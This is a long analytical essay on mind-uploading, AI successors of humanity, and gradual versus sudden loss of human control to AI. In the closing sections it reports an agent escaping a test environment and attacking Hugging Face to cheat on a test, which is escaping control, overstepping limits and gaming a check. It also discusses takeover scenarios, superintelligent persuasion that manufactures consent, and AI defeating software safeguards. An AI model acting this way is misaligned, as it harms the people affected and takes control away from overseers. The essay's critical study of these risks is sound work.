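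*Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* argues that people could survive gradual uploading even if they could not survive a scan and copy, against Wiley and Koene, who hold that the two are equivalent. The paper bases the difference on immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states produce its own later states. During gradual replacement, the brain keeps working, and its state at each moment helps produce the next. In a scan and copy, the brain produces a file, which someone later uses to start another system.

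This distinction would matter to Dave even after a successful gradual upload. If only an unbroken causal process preserves him, the first hardware upgrade could kill him, because technicians routinely move software by copying it to a new machine and deleting the old version.

### Branching and Parfit's view

Michael Cerullo accepts that one person can continue as two, which most theories try to avoid. In his view, consciousness continues wherever psychological structure does, even in several places. If the original survives alongside the upload, Dave's consciousness branches and continues in both. Each branch continues Dave whether or not the other exists, so he would also survive an upload that destroyed the original.

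The difficulty is what "continues" means. If it means being the same person, BioDave and DigiDave are one person with two streams of experience, and if one commits murder, the other is guilty too. If it means something weaker, Cerullo's position is close to one that the British philosopher Derek Parfit had already defended without claiming that identity branches. For this reason, critics have objected that branching identity adds little to Parfit's account.

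Parfit argued that what matters is having the right psychological relation to a later person, not being identical to that person. He considered a patient whose two brain hemispheres go into different bodies and both work well. Neither of the resulting people can be the patient, since there are two of them, but it would be odd to call the outcome as bad as death. If only one hemisphere had worked, that would have counted as survival, and the success of the other can hardly be a disaster. Both people have the right psychological relation to the patient. Parfit did not discuss uploading, but Chalmers applies his idea to it and considers this the best reply to the argument from BioDave and DigiDave.

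The view is hardest to accept for the person left behind. Suppose a clinic scans Dave on Monday and starts running the upload, and on Tuesday a doctor tells BioDave that he has a day to live. If Parfit is right, BioDave should find this much less frightening than an ordinary death, because somebody with nearly all his memories and plans will carry on. Most people would probably still be terrified. Parfit could reply that they are afraid because they mistakenly believe there is some deep fact about who they are. His view also doesn't settle the practical dispute. If both Daves have what matters, it is unclear why BioDave should keep the house.

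In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, the philosopher Jonah Goldwater argues that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object, like a novel. A novel can have any number of copies, and burning one does not destroy the novel. But the leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as a particular thing, so Goldwater concludes that they can't allow uploading and that Chalmers's defence of it fails. If a mind were abstract, an upload could be a second instance of Dave, just as a library can have a second copy of *Emma*. The comparison has a problem, because tearing one copy of *Emma* does nothing to the others, whereas it would seem to BioDave that hurting him hurts Dave.

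### Deciding without an answer

Philosophers have not agreed on any of these views. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 34% favoured a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter elsewhere, 38% called this survival and 31% called it death. Their answers varied greatly with the theory of identity they held.

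| View of identity | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Some further fact, beyond body and psychology | 33% | 47% |

The teleporter is an easier case than uploading, because the duplicate has a living brain. A philosopher could accept that people survive teleporting and still doubt that a computer can be conscious.

Asking the upload would not show whether Dave had survived. DigiDave would remember walking into the clinic and would sincerely say that the procedure had worked, whether he was Dave or a new person with Dave's memories. Unlike with other risky operations, even a thousand contented patients would be no evidence that anyone had survived.

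Chalmers leans towards thinking he would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure and says he would hesitate before trying it. He is reasonably confident about gradual uploading and would choose it over living on in an increasingly slow biological body. Someone with the same doubts but only a few days to live has less reason to hesitate than a healthy 30-year-old, who would lose decades of life if the upload turned out to be somebody else.

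Some people already pay companies to freeze their brains after death, hoping to be revived or uploaded later, and they can leave instructions about which they would prefer. Someone who holds a biological view should ask the company to wait until it can revive the brain itself. On a psychological view, the person would also survive as an upload if freezing preserves enough of the information in the brain, but nobody knows whether it does.

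Chalmers goes further and suggests that a superintelligence might rebuild a dead person from brain scans, videos, letters and other people's recollections. The diary example counts against this method, because records of what someone said and did contain far less information than the brain that produced them. A superintelligence could rule out many possible brains, but many others might fit the same letters, so the reconstructed person might remember a childhood that never happened.

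## Whether machine or posthuman successors would continue human history

The question of whether a person survives a great change also applies to humanity as a whole. Suppose that by 2300 biological humans have died out, or a few million live in retirement, while other minds run a flourishing civilisation. Historians of that time might treat our wars and discoveries as the early part of their own history, or they might study us as we study the dinosaurs, as creatures that lived here before them.

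Whether machine or posthuman successors would continue human history is separate from whether their world would be good. A cruel human empire would still continue our history, and aliens who settled an empty Earth would not, however admirable they were.

### Five possible links

Successors could descend from us, either by birth or because we designed them. They could keep our memory and culture, knowing our past and using the languages, laws and stories that came out of it. They could share our values, caring about many of the same things as ends in themselves. They could be conscious, so that their lives felt like something to them. People could also have freely chosen to hand the world over to them when they were able to refuse.

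Successors could have some of these links to us without the others. If a spacecraft carried frozen embryos to another planet and machines raised the children without mentioning Earth, the children would be our conscious descendants but would have no human past. Aliens who dug up a library and decided to live by the books of Confucius and Jane Austen would have our culture without descending from us. Other aliens might value friendship and justice without ever having heard of humans. If the last people voted to leave the planet to the octopuses, we would have freely chosen our successors, but nobody would call what they did next human history.

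Developers face a small version of this problem when they copy or retrain an AI system. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) points out that a later system can keep much of an earlier one's structure, but that this doesn't settle whether the two are the same entity. Someone has to decide that, as governments do when a state breaks up. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its seat at the United Nations with little objection, but after Yugoslavia broke up, the UN refused to let Serbia and Montenegro keep the Yugoslav seat and told them to apply as a new member. In both cases other states were there to judge the claim. If humans were gone, only the successors would be left to judge whether they continued human history.

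### Descent through culture

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose growth model reaches infinity in finite time, thought machines would be our rightful heirs. In passages from *Mind Children* (1988) reproduced on organism.earth, he described a future in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argued that people have two inheritances, genes and culture. When a person dies, their genes usually survive in children and relatives, but much of what they learned is lost. Human DNA would be "out of a job" once machines could maintain and improve themselves and pass culture directly from one generation to the next.

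The Futurist (1999) quotes Moravec's prediction that these machines would "share our goals and values". His own forecast gives reasons to doubt that this would last. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) imagines people on Earth living on taxes from robot companies, while built-in laws keep the companies obedient. Anyone who wants to become a robot must give up their vote, their income and the right to live on Earth, in return for a severance payment and complete freedom in space. There the former humans mix with company divisions whose parent firms have failed, until the origins of either group hardly matter.

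The companies' built-in laws lose their importance in space, where the divisions rewrite themselves without direction from human voters. Moravec expected natural selection to determine which principles survive. He thought former humans would stay decent, partly because a good reputation is valuable among immortals. But he also expected those who fell behind to be "eaten", and thought this might routinely happen to people who left Earth too late. The successors he describes would certainly start with our culture but might not keep our values.

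Hanson goes further and calls AI systems our literal descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he uses the definition from the general theory of Darwinian selection, where a thing's descendants are similar later things that it causes to exist. Genes are only one way to produce them. By this definition, a novel that inspires other novels and a pebble that knocks other pebbles forward both have descendants. Hanson grants that pebbles are poor descendants, because they share few features with whoever kicked them and soon stop, but AI systems inherit far more from us and could continue indefinitely. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he adds that selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even strange ones, so fighting ours would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

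A reader replied to Hanson that broadening a word's meaning gives nobody a reason to care about the things it newly covers. That seems right. Natural selection also favours tapeworms, but nobody thinks that is a reason to support them.

The instinct to indulge offspring can also misfire. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, even when the chick has grown much bigger than the warbler. Hanson could answer that AI inherits a great deal from us, whereas a cuckoo inherits nothing from the warbler. But people would still need to check what a particular system had inherited before they indulged it, because human culture contains instructions for torture as well as for nursing.

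### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society richer and more intricate than ours in which nobody is conscious, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society gradually. Uploaded minds might hand over parts of their thinking to more efficient software, gaining an advantage each time, until no conscious beings were left.

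Such a society might descend from us, keep our archives, build concert halls and behave as though it shared our values. Human history would continue if history is only a sequence of connected events. But if human history is the history of what people lived through, it would have ended, just as it would if an asteroid had killed everyone.

David Pearce thinks that digital successors would be empty in this way. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) calls digital computers "zombies" and says that a chart of their growth in sentience would show no progress. Pearce expects our successors to be our biological descendants, who will edit their own genes with AI as a tool. Changes to embryos alone would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to produce superintelligence, but adults who rewrote their own genes could speed this up.

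Pearce's main reason is the binding problem, the puzzle of how billions of separate neurons produce a single unified experience. *An Organic Singularity* predicts that ordinary computers will never solve it and that nobody will ever upload a mind. Pearce suspects that brains rely on quantum effects, and he predicts that sensitive enough instruments will find organised quantum effects lasting less than a trillionth of a second. Experiments could prove that prediction wrong. Nobody knows how to measure sentience in a machine, so his flat chart of it can't be tested, and a rising chart would have no better support.

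Even if Pearce is right about computers, the posthuman descendants he envisions might have little in common with us. He hopes they will make unpleasant experience physically impossible. Someone who had never felt grief could follow the plot of *Hamlet* and still miss most of what it is about. Pearce compares the end of "archaic" humanity to small children growing up, but adults can remember being unhappy as children, and people who had never suffered would have no such memory.

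Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society closer to us in this respect. Most of its members are uploads, copied from perhaps a thousand unusually productive people. They typically think about a thousand times as fast as we do and earn barely enough to keep running, while ordinary humans live off their investments. The uploads remember human childhoods, and if Chalmers is right about uploading, they have human feelings. But a thousand people out of today's 8.3 billion is about one in eight million, so the uploads would not carry on the memories and character of nearly everyone alive today.

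| Imagined future | Descent | Memory and culture | Shared values | Consciousness | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce's enhanced humans | By birth | Probably | Partly | Yes | By adults for themselves, and by parents for children |
| Hanson's uploads | Copies of about a thousand people | Yes | At first | Disputed | Perhaps by the people scanned |
| Bostrom's empty society | By copying and design | Yes, as records | In behaviour only | No | Possible |
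| Tegmark's descendants | By design | Yes | Probably many | Not specified | Yes, if the consent is genuine |
| Tegmark's conquerors | By design | Possible | Not about human survival | Not specified | No |

### The case for stepping aside

Some philosophers and technologists think people should welcome being replaced. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that people will be able to build conscious minds with any traits they choose, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices and illnesses. He also holds that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if we would have to give up comparatively little to do so. He concludes that we should let humanity die out and give its resources to artificial creatures with better lives.

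Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humans. Each generation could instead be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial children for company. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that designers could create far more varied beings, and that a few small human communities could remain.

The principle applies only if we would give up little, and Shiller's reasons for thinking we would are weak. Many people build their lives around children, a nation, a faith or a craft that they hope will outlast them. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex, but it also resembles a mother's attachment to her son, and nobody expects her to exchange him for a happier child. Shiller acknowledges that sceptics may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

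A movement has since formed around the idea. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that AI should aim at a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life, according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in New York, which Sigal Samuel of Vox describes in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and suggested that AI might carry it further. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Samuel calls the view highly influential, but attending the symposium did not necessarily mean agreeing with it. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool.

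Faggella's torch image treats consciousness as what must be passed on, so his case fails if Pearce is right that computers cannot be conscious. Humans who could not tell whether their successors were conscious would be wise not to let those successors replace them.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, considers succession inevitable. He told Patel in September 2025 that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He said it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring. Patel replied that kinship would be little comfort, because people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis even though Nazis were human.

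### Objections to any replacement

Other writers think that replacing humanity would be a catastrophe even if the successors were splendid. *Eigenism* (2026) argues that individuals matter most when they bring something irreplaceable to a community. It supports this with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what each member adds to a group, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

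Suppose a poet adds 10 units of value to a group, and an AI system also adds 10, but further copies of that system add nothing. If there are two copies, each is equally likely to join first, so each has a Shapley value of 5. With a thousand copies, each has a value of 0.01, while the poet still has 10. Creating many identical contented minds therefore wouldn't make up for losing the poet. *Eigenism* recommends withholding significant autonomy from AI systems until they have become part of human society, which takes time.

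This answer works well against a plan for billions of copies but less well against Shiller, whose successors could all be different. It also gives little weight to a person who adds nothing unusual. A stronger objection would be that people deserve protection because they already exist and have lives of their own, regardless of how much they add.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that the movement appeals to people because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and believing that humanity's replacement is heroic or inevitable eases the pain. He may well be right about why the idea spreads, but comforting beliefs are sometimes true, and the belief that AI will remain a harmless tool is also comforting.

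### The same ending, with consent or by force

Two of the futures in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* end with no humans and a thriving civilisation of machines. In the conquerors outcome, as Conn summarises it, AI decides that people are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand. In the descendants outcome, AI gives people "a graceful exit", and they feel as proud as parents whose child will achieve what they only dreamed of.

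One difference is that the conquerors kill people who wanted to live. Whether anything else is wrong depends on one's view of extinction. Torres (2025) describes three views in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, so a truly voluntary and painless extinction would not be a tragedy. On a further-loss view, the absence of humans is an additional loss, which both outcomes involve. On a pro-extinctionist view, a world without humans would be better, although someone who holds it can still condemn murder.

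Consent and shared values are different links between us and our successors, but consent can be evidence of shared values. Minds that waited for people's agreement when they could have used force would have shown some respect for other beings. If they instead exterminated the only other civilisation they had met, we would have reason to doubt that they shared our values, however many of our books they kept.

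Human approval of machine successors is evidence that they would continue human history only if the successors did not produce that approval themselves. In a 1995 interview recorded by Elon University, Moravec described how people would buy their successors one model at a time. They would buy a robot to clean the house, then one that learns, then one that seems to care about them. The last model would be more intelligent and, out of love for its owners, would talk them out of wishes it thought unwise. People might choose each purchase freely, but nobody in this account ever decides whether humanity should be replaced.

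A superintelligence could also ask the question openly but be so persuasive that the answer would mean little. Suppose an honest friend can talk you into 90% of good plans but only 20% of bad ones. Your agreement is four and a half times as likely if the plan is good, so other people can treat it as evidence that the plan is good. If a superintelligence could talk you into 99% of plans of either kind, your agreement would give them no such evidence. This would be true even if the superintelligence never lied, since it could choose which facts to mention.

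Consent can be valid even when it follows persuasion. A surgeon may persuade a frightened patient to have an operation, and the consent is valid if the patient understood the risks and could have refused. People could protect a decision about succession in similar ways, for example by setting the conditions before any such persuader existed, or by giving opponents an equally capable adviser. They would also need to protect those who said no, because a majority has no right to give up other people's future. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, which fits badly with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people are not being asked for consent if the change will happen whatever they say.

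### Whether a Roman would recognise us

Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of AI because they forget how much human values change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he argues that human culture is highly flexible, that it changes roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that all of these changes will probably speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Even without AI, our biological descendants would then soon have values very different from ours. He asks whether it matters if descendants with such different values are machines instead of biological offspring.

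We use the same alphabet as a Roman senator in the year 100, name two months after Julius Caesar and Augustus, and speak languages full of Latin words. If the senator has any living descendants, he probably has millions. He would be astonished that slavery is illegal, and dismayed that Rome's most famous resident is the pope, a leader of the Christians, whom Roman governors were putting to death in the senator's time. He might deny that we continue Rome's history, since its gods and empire are gone, but it would be harder for him to deny that we continue human history, because he already accepted that Greeks and Persians, with other gods and customs, were part of it.

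Large changes in values, then, don't by themselves break the continuity of human history. But we have more in common with the senator than Hanson's comparison suggests. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a debate in which Hanson's opponent argued that a core of human values has changed little, perhaps because people are all the same kind of biological creature. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. That may be so, but Cicero's letters about the death of his daughter are still easy to understand after two thousand years. Anthropologists have found great variety among cultures, but all their members had once been babies and would grow old, so these findings can't show how far a mind without that background might differ.

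The pace of change matters as well. About 75 generations separate us from the senator, and each of them brought up the next, argued with it and usually recognised it. Hanson allows that a faster world might pack as much cultural change into a decade as we would otherwise see in a thousand years. At that rate, all the change since the year 100 would fit into less than twenty years, about the time it takes to bring up one child.

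People in Hanson's faster world would have to share it with successors who were more powerful than they were and wanted different things, whereas the senator never had to live under our laws or compete with us for a house. Hanson acknowledges this, and hopes only that older minds might be allowed to retire on their investments. Rapid change would also remove the chance to correct mistakes. Abolishing slavery took centuries, and the people who did it had time to see what was wrong with it.

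In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson objects that stopping AI from changing its priorities would require unprecedented power over descendants. Developers already have some of that power, because they can train an AI system, test it and retrain it before release, whereas parents cannot choose their child's character before birth. The fact that earlier generations lacked this power seems a poor reason to give it up.

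Hanson does not regard ordinary drift as safe either. According to The Trajectory, Faggella's interview series, he warns that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that the present world order will probably collapse unless it changes course radically. He thinks culture stayed healthy until a few centuries ago partly because people were reluctant to change and their surroundings changed slowly. A handover within a decade would lack both of these conditions.

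## Whether the danger needs a sudden break

Several writers expect very powerful AI to arrive without any sudden break. Some of them find this reassuring, and a slower transition would give human culture more time to adapt. Others think people could lose control of their future as completely over fifty years as over a few days.

### Chaisson's long view

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson treats intelligent machines as the latest stage in a history that began with the first galaxies. He compares galaxies, animals and machines by their energy rate density. *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015) defines this as the energy available for work that passes through a system per unit of time and mass. A human brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so its energy rate density is about 14 watts per kilogram.

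In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), Chaisson ranks stars and galaxies among the lowest organised structures and brains among the highest living things. Plants' value on his scale rose nearly tenfold over a few hundred million years.

| System | Watts per kilogram | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stars and galaxies | 0.0000001 to 0.01 | Chaisson's range |
| Plants such as maize | about 1 | Chaisson's estimate |
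| Resting human body | about 1 | 80 watts, 70 kg |
| Human brain | about 14 | 20 watts, 1.4 kg |
| Family car at full power | about 67 | 100 kilowatts, 1,500 kg |
| Rack of AI servers | about 86 | 120 kilowatts, 1,400 kg |

The sequel, *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), plots such values over about 14 billion years and finds a clear rise. Machines continue this trend, which is far older than humanity. Eden reports that Chaisson sees no reason to call superintelligence "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems".

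Chaisson stresses the optimised use of energy, but energy rate density measures only how fast energy flows through each kilogram, not what the energy does. A hair dryer that draws 2,000 watts and weighs half a kilogram scores 4,000 watts per kilogram, nearly 300 times as much as a brain. A chess champion's brain scores about the same as a beginner's, and a new chip that did the same calculations on half the power would score lower than the old one. The scale therefore can't show whether machines have become more intelligent than people, or who controls them.

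Chaisson could also be right about the cosmos without people being any safer. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen. That too was one step among many, but the oxygen probably killed many of the microbes around them.

### Losing control without a takeover

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no machine ever tried to seize it. In outline, the argument runs:

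1. Companies, governments and culture serve people partly because they depend on people.
2. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role.
3. Organisations that keep relying on people lose out to those that don't.
4. As the dependence fades, so does much of the pressure to serve human interests.
5. People then have less and less power to reverse the change.

Workers have bargaining power because employers need them, and they lose it when machines can do their jobs. A strike by bus drivers, for example, wouldn't stop buses that drive themselves. People without wages also have less to spend, so companies gain less from pleasing them.

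Culture has so far spread from one human mind to another, so ideas that ruin their followers have been at some disadvantage. If AI systems produced most songs, news and arguments, and were many people's closest companions, ideas could spread without relying much on human minds.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In early 1917, soldiers in Petrograd stopped firing on the crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. A ruler whose machines collected the revenue and policed the streets would not face that risk. Kulveit and colleagues discuss rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create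 them, at least for a few decades.

Each loss makes the others harder to repair. People who lose their jobs would normally turn to the state for help, but the state may by then get most of its revenue from the companies that replaced them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the result as a drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

The danger does not require a break in any measured curve. Suppose machines take over another 2% of a government's decisions every year. The graph is a straight line, and anyone can forecast that it will reach 100% after fifty years. At some point before then, the last officials who could have done the work themselves retire, and people lose control, even though the graph rises by the same 2% that year as in any other.

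People can hand over a decision without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and having no realistic way to restore it. A city that hires a company to run its waterworks can take back control by cancelling the contract, but cancelling does little if the city has also sold the pipes and dismissed its engineers.

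*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, makes a similar distinction for individuals. Following an AI system's advice does not in itself disempower someone. That depends partly on whether the advice distorts their view of reality or their values. The study also predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. The early stages could therefore look like a gain in human power, because every winning team would include people.

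Jedlička also describes a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption slowly wear down society until it collapses. The decline is gradual at first, but the collapse would break almost every trend. Under Kulveit's argument, by contrast, output could keep growing for ever.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

People might keep control as owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages but finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated. In an online discussion of the original version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic points out that shareholders already profit from companies they barely understand. If AI ran those companies, shareholders could still collect the profits and spend them as they liked.

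Owners could stay rich this way, but billions of people own no shares. The critic therefore expects a few people to end up with power, rather than everyone losing it. The two outcomes might feel much the same to a citizen without shares or influence, but they call for different remedies, because a country can tax or break up a fortune only if people still have the power to do it.

Another participant doubts that the argument works if developers can easily make each AI system do what its designers intend, because people don't want to lose control and would ask their AI systems what was coming and how to prevent it. But good advice does not remove competition. If every fishing captain has an honest adviser who warns that the cod will run out, each captain still does better by fishing today unless the others also stop. The advisers could help the captains negotiate a quota, so reliable AI would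 reduce the danger but not remove it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the worry about politics by saying that "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." They may well keep the right to do these things, but its value depends on whether a government can carry out what voters choose. If one AI system ran the pensions, courts and hospitals, and nobody else knew how, a parliament could vote to switch it off but could hardly do so without shutting down those services.

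Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People are unlikely to do nothing as they lose their livelihoods. They form unions, sue, boycott and elect politicians who promise bans, and any of these could slow or reverse the drift. Leaving this out is a serious gap in the argument, but resistance can fail. English textile workers smashed machines from 1811 onwards, and the government sent soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital crime.

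Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, their withdrawals can make it fail. Similarly, the expectation of a technological singularity could cause what he calls a "social singularity", a sudden break in society before the machines arrive. Politics may therefore change abruptly even if the technology improves smoothly.

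### The gentle singularity

Sam Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" on his blog in June 2025. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* quotes its opening: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises several feedback loops he described: AI speeds up research, which produces better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "ChatGPT is already more powerful"*, he was proud of a line he wrote without AI help: "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly".

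In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) treats the horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. A traveller can cross a large black hole's horizon without noticing, so ordinary daily life is no evidence against Altman's claim. But a traveller who has crossed cannot turn back, whereas OpenAI temporarily halted the training of its strongest models in September 2026. The halt shows that the company can still stop, though not that the whole industry would.

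Altman went further in July 2026 and said the singularity was already here. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, wrote the same on X. A few days earlier, an agent powered by two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal test. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agent was still trying to complete a task people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

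Whether Altman and Musk are right depends on the definition.

| Definition | What it requires | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine and an intelligence explosion | Not by any public system |
| Vinge | Superhuman minds and the end of the human era | No |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A period of very fast change that transforms life irreversibly | Arguably beginning |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | People whose minds extend into the cloud | No |
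| Hanson | Growth far above its earlier trend | No, the world economy grows at about 3% a year |
| Chalmers, loose sense | Ever-faster change with unpredictable consequences | Yes |
| Chalmers, moderate sense | An intelligence explosion | Too early to tell |

Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual version with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's. But Kurzweil denied in 2005 that there would be any rupture, and apart from the loose sense, his early definition fits Altman's claim best. Altman's claim is easiest to defend in the loose sense, but that sense is also the least alarming, because it is broad enough to fit much of the nineteenth century.

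### Institutions that set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI may transform society as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. They divide progress into inventing methods, developing products, deciding to adopt them, and diffusion, in which people and organisations reorganise around the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

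Electric generators made no clear difference to productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first power station. Factory owners gained little by electrifying an old building. They also had to redesign the layout around production lines, train workers differently and give them more autonomy.

The stages can also take very different lengths of time in AI. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve by practising and learning from the results, but developing them took over two decades because practice on real roads can kill people. Much knowledge in organisations is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

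Narayanan and Kapoor think people should worry about AI's power more than its intelligence. A machine's owners can limit what it can do instead of relying on it to have good goals. They can give it only the permissions it needs, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do much of this out of self-interest, since AI that makes costly mistakes is bad for business. The self-driving company Cruise, for example, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more cautious.

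Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the harms of social media were hard to trace to a product and that regulators were slow. The harms of gradual disempowerment look similarly hard to trace. A company that replaces its managers with AI may make fewer mistakes and earn more, while the public loses a little influence that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Slow adoption therefore doesn't refute Kulveit's argument, which describes what could happen during the decades AI takes to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI, although a state's need for soldiers is one of the ties to its citizens that Kulveit expects to weaken.

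In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they had written so little about recursive self-improvement. They argue that the main limits on AI are external, so it can't overcome them by redesigning itself. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes are well known, and a more intelligent computer would not change this by itself.

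Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since announced, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now treat each bottleneck as a problem to work on. For example, if AI finds new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they want to know whether trials could safely be faster. They also criticise people who simply want to protect existing institutions from change.

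### Fast progress inside laboratories

The slow stages apply to society at large, but a laboratory that uses AI to improve AI can skip most of them. It needs no customers or regulatory approval, and its staff are programmers who already know the tools. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which shows that using AI this way can matter while hospitals and law firms have hardly changed. A laboratory could in principle build a superintelligence before most companies had learned to use this year's models.

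This is the main disagreement with people who fear an intelligence explosion. The journalist Derek Thompson praised the 2025 essay as one of the best he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong about self-improvement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replies that the essay argues separately about jobs and safety, and that only the jobs argument depends on slow diffusion. For safety, the reply recommends resilience, meaning defences spread across society, because a ban on spreading dangerous AI would depend on a single chokepoint.

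The attack on Hugging Face counts against part of the safety argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not during development, but the models in this attack did their damage during an internal test. The two could answer that an agent with a path to the internet is in effect already deployed, and that stronger barriers would have stopped it. That may be true of this agent, but many of the barriers they recommend are software, and a system that gets better at finding flaws in software also gets better at removing those barriers. Some limits outside an AI system therefore weaken as it improves.

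Building factories and power lines and holding elections would still take time. That delay would offer less protection if a superintelligence could do serious harm with what already exists, such as computer networks, bank accounts and people willing to work for money.

### What suddenness adds

A sudden change leaves less time to respond. If a government needs three years to pass and start enforcing a law, it can respond ten times during a change that takes thirty years, but not once during a change that takes two. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that gradual disempowerment may be slow only compared with an overnight takeover, and could still take just a few years.

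Speed also leaves fewer chances to correct mistakes. If an AI system has 1,000 serious faults and each round of use and repair removes half of those that remain, it has 500 after one round and about one after ten. This assumes that people can see the faults and still have the power to fix them. In a slow decline, people may not see the faults, because each generation treats the amount of influence it grew up with as normal.

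The faster progress is, the more a lead in time matters. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of its rival. If capability doubles every two years, the leader's systems are about 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable, which might be enough to dominate everyone else. Slow progress is more likely to leave several competitors who can check one another, although competition would also push them to replace people with AI.

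A slow change has dangers of its own. A coup happens on a particular day, and people know whom to resist. But if power passes to machines through thousands of purchases and reorganisations, each of which saves money, there may never be a day when resistance seems worthwhile.

### The warnings without a sudden break

Hawking's claim that the danger lies in AI's competence, not malice, does not depend on speed. A reservoir floods the anthill whether it fills overnight or over ten years. But if AI advanced slowly, people, unlike the ants, could use the time to prevent the harm.

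Hawking's argument that biological evolution is too slow becomes weaker if the transition takes fifty years. Genes would hardly change in that time, but schools, laws and tools could change a great deal, and people have always adapted mainly through these. Hawking also warned that most people could become miserably poor if the owners of machines refused to share the wealth. That warning becomes more central, because Kulveit's argument begins with economic dependence.

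Hawking's picture of AI taking off on its own and redesigning itself ever faster requires rapid change. So does his phrase about the last event in human history, taken literally, because historians might be unable to name any event in a gradual loss of control.

Tegmark's claims that machines can outthink brains, and that control tends to follow intelligence, do not depend on how fast machines improve. Gradual improvement would make it easier to meet his demand that people settle a machine's goals beforehand, because they could revise the goals with every new version. They would still have to finish before they lost the power to make changes, and they might not be able to tell when that would happen if the improvement were gradual.

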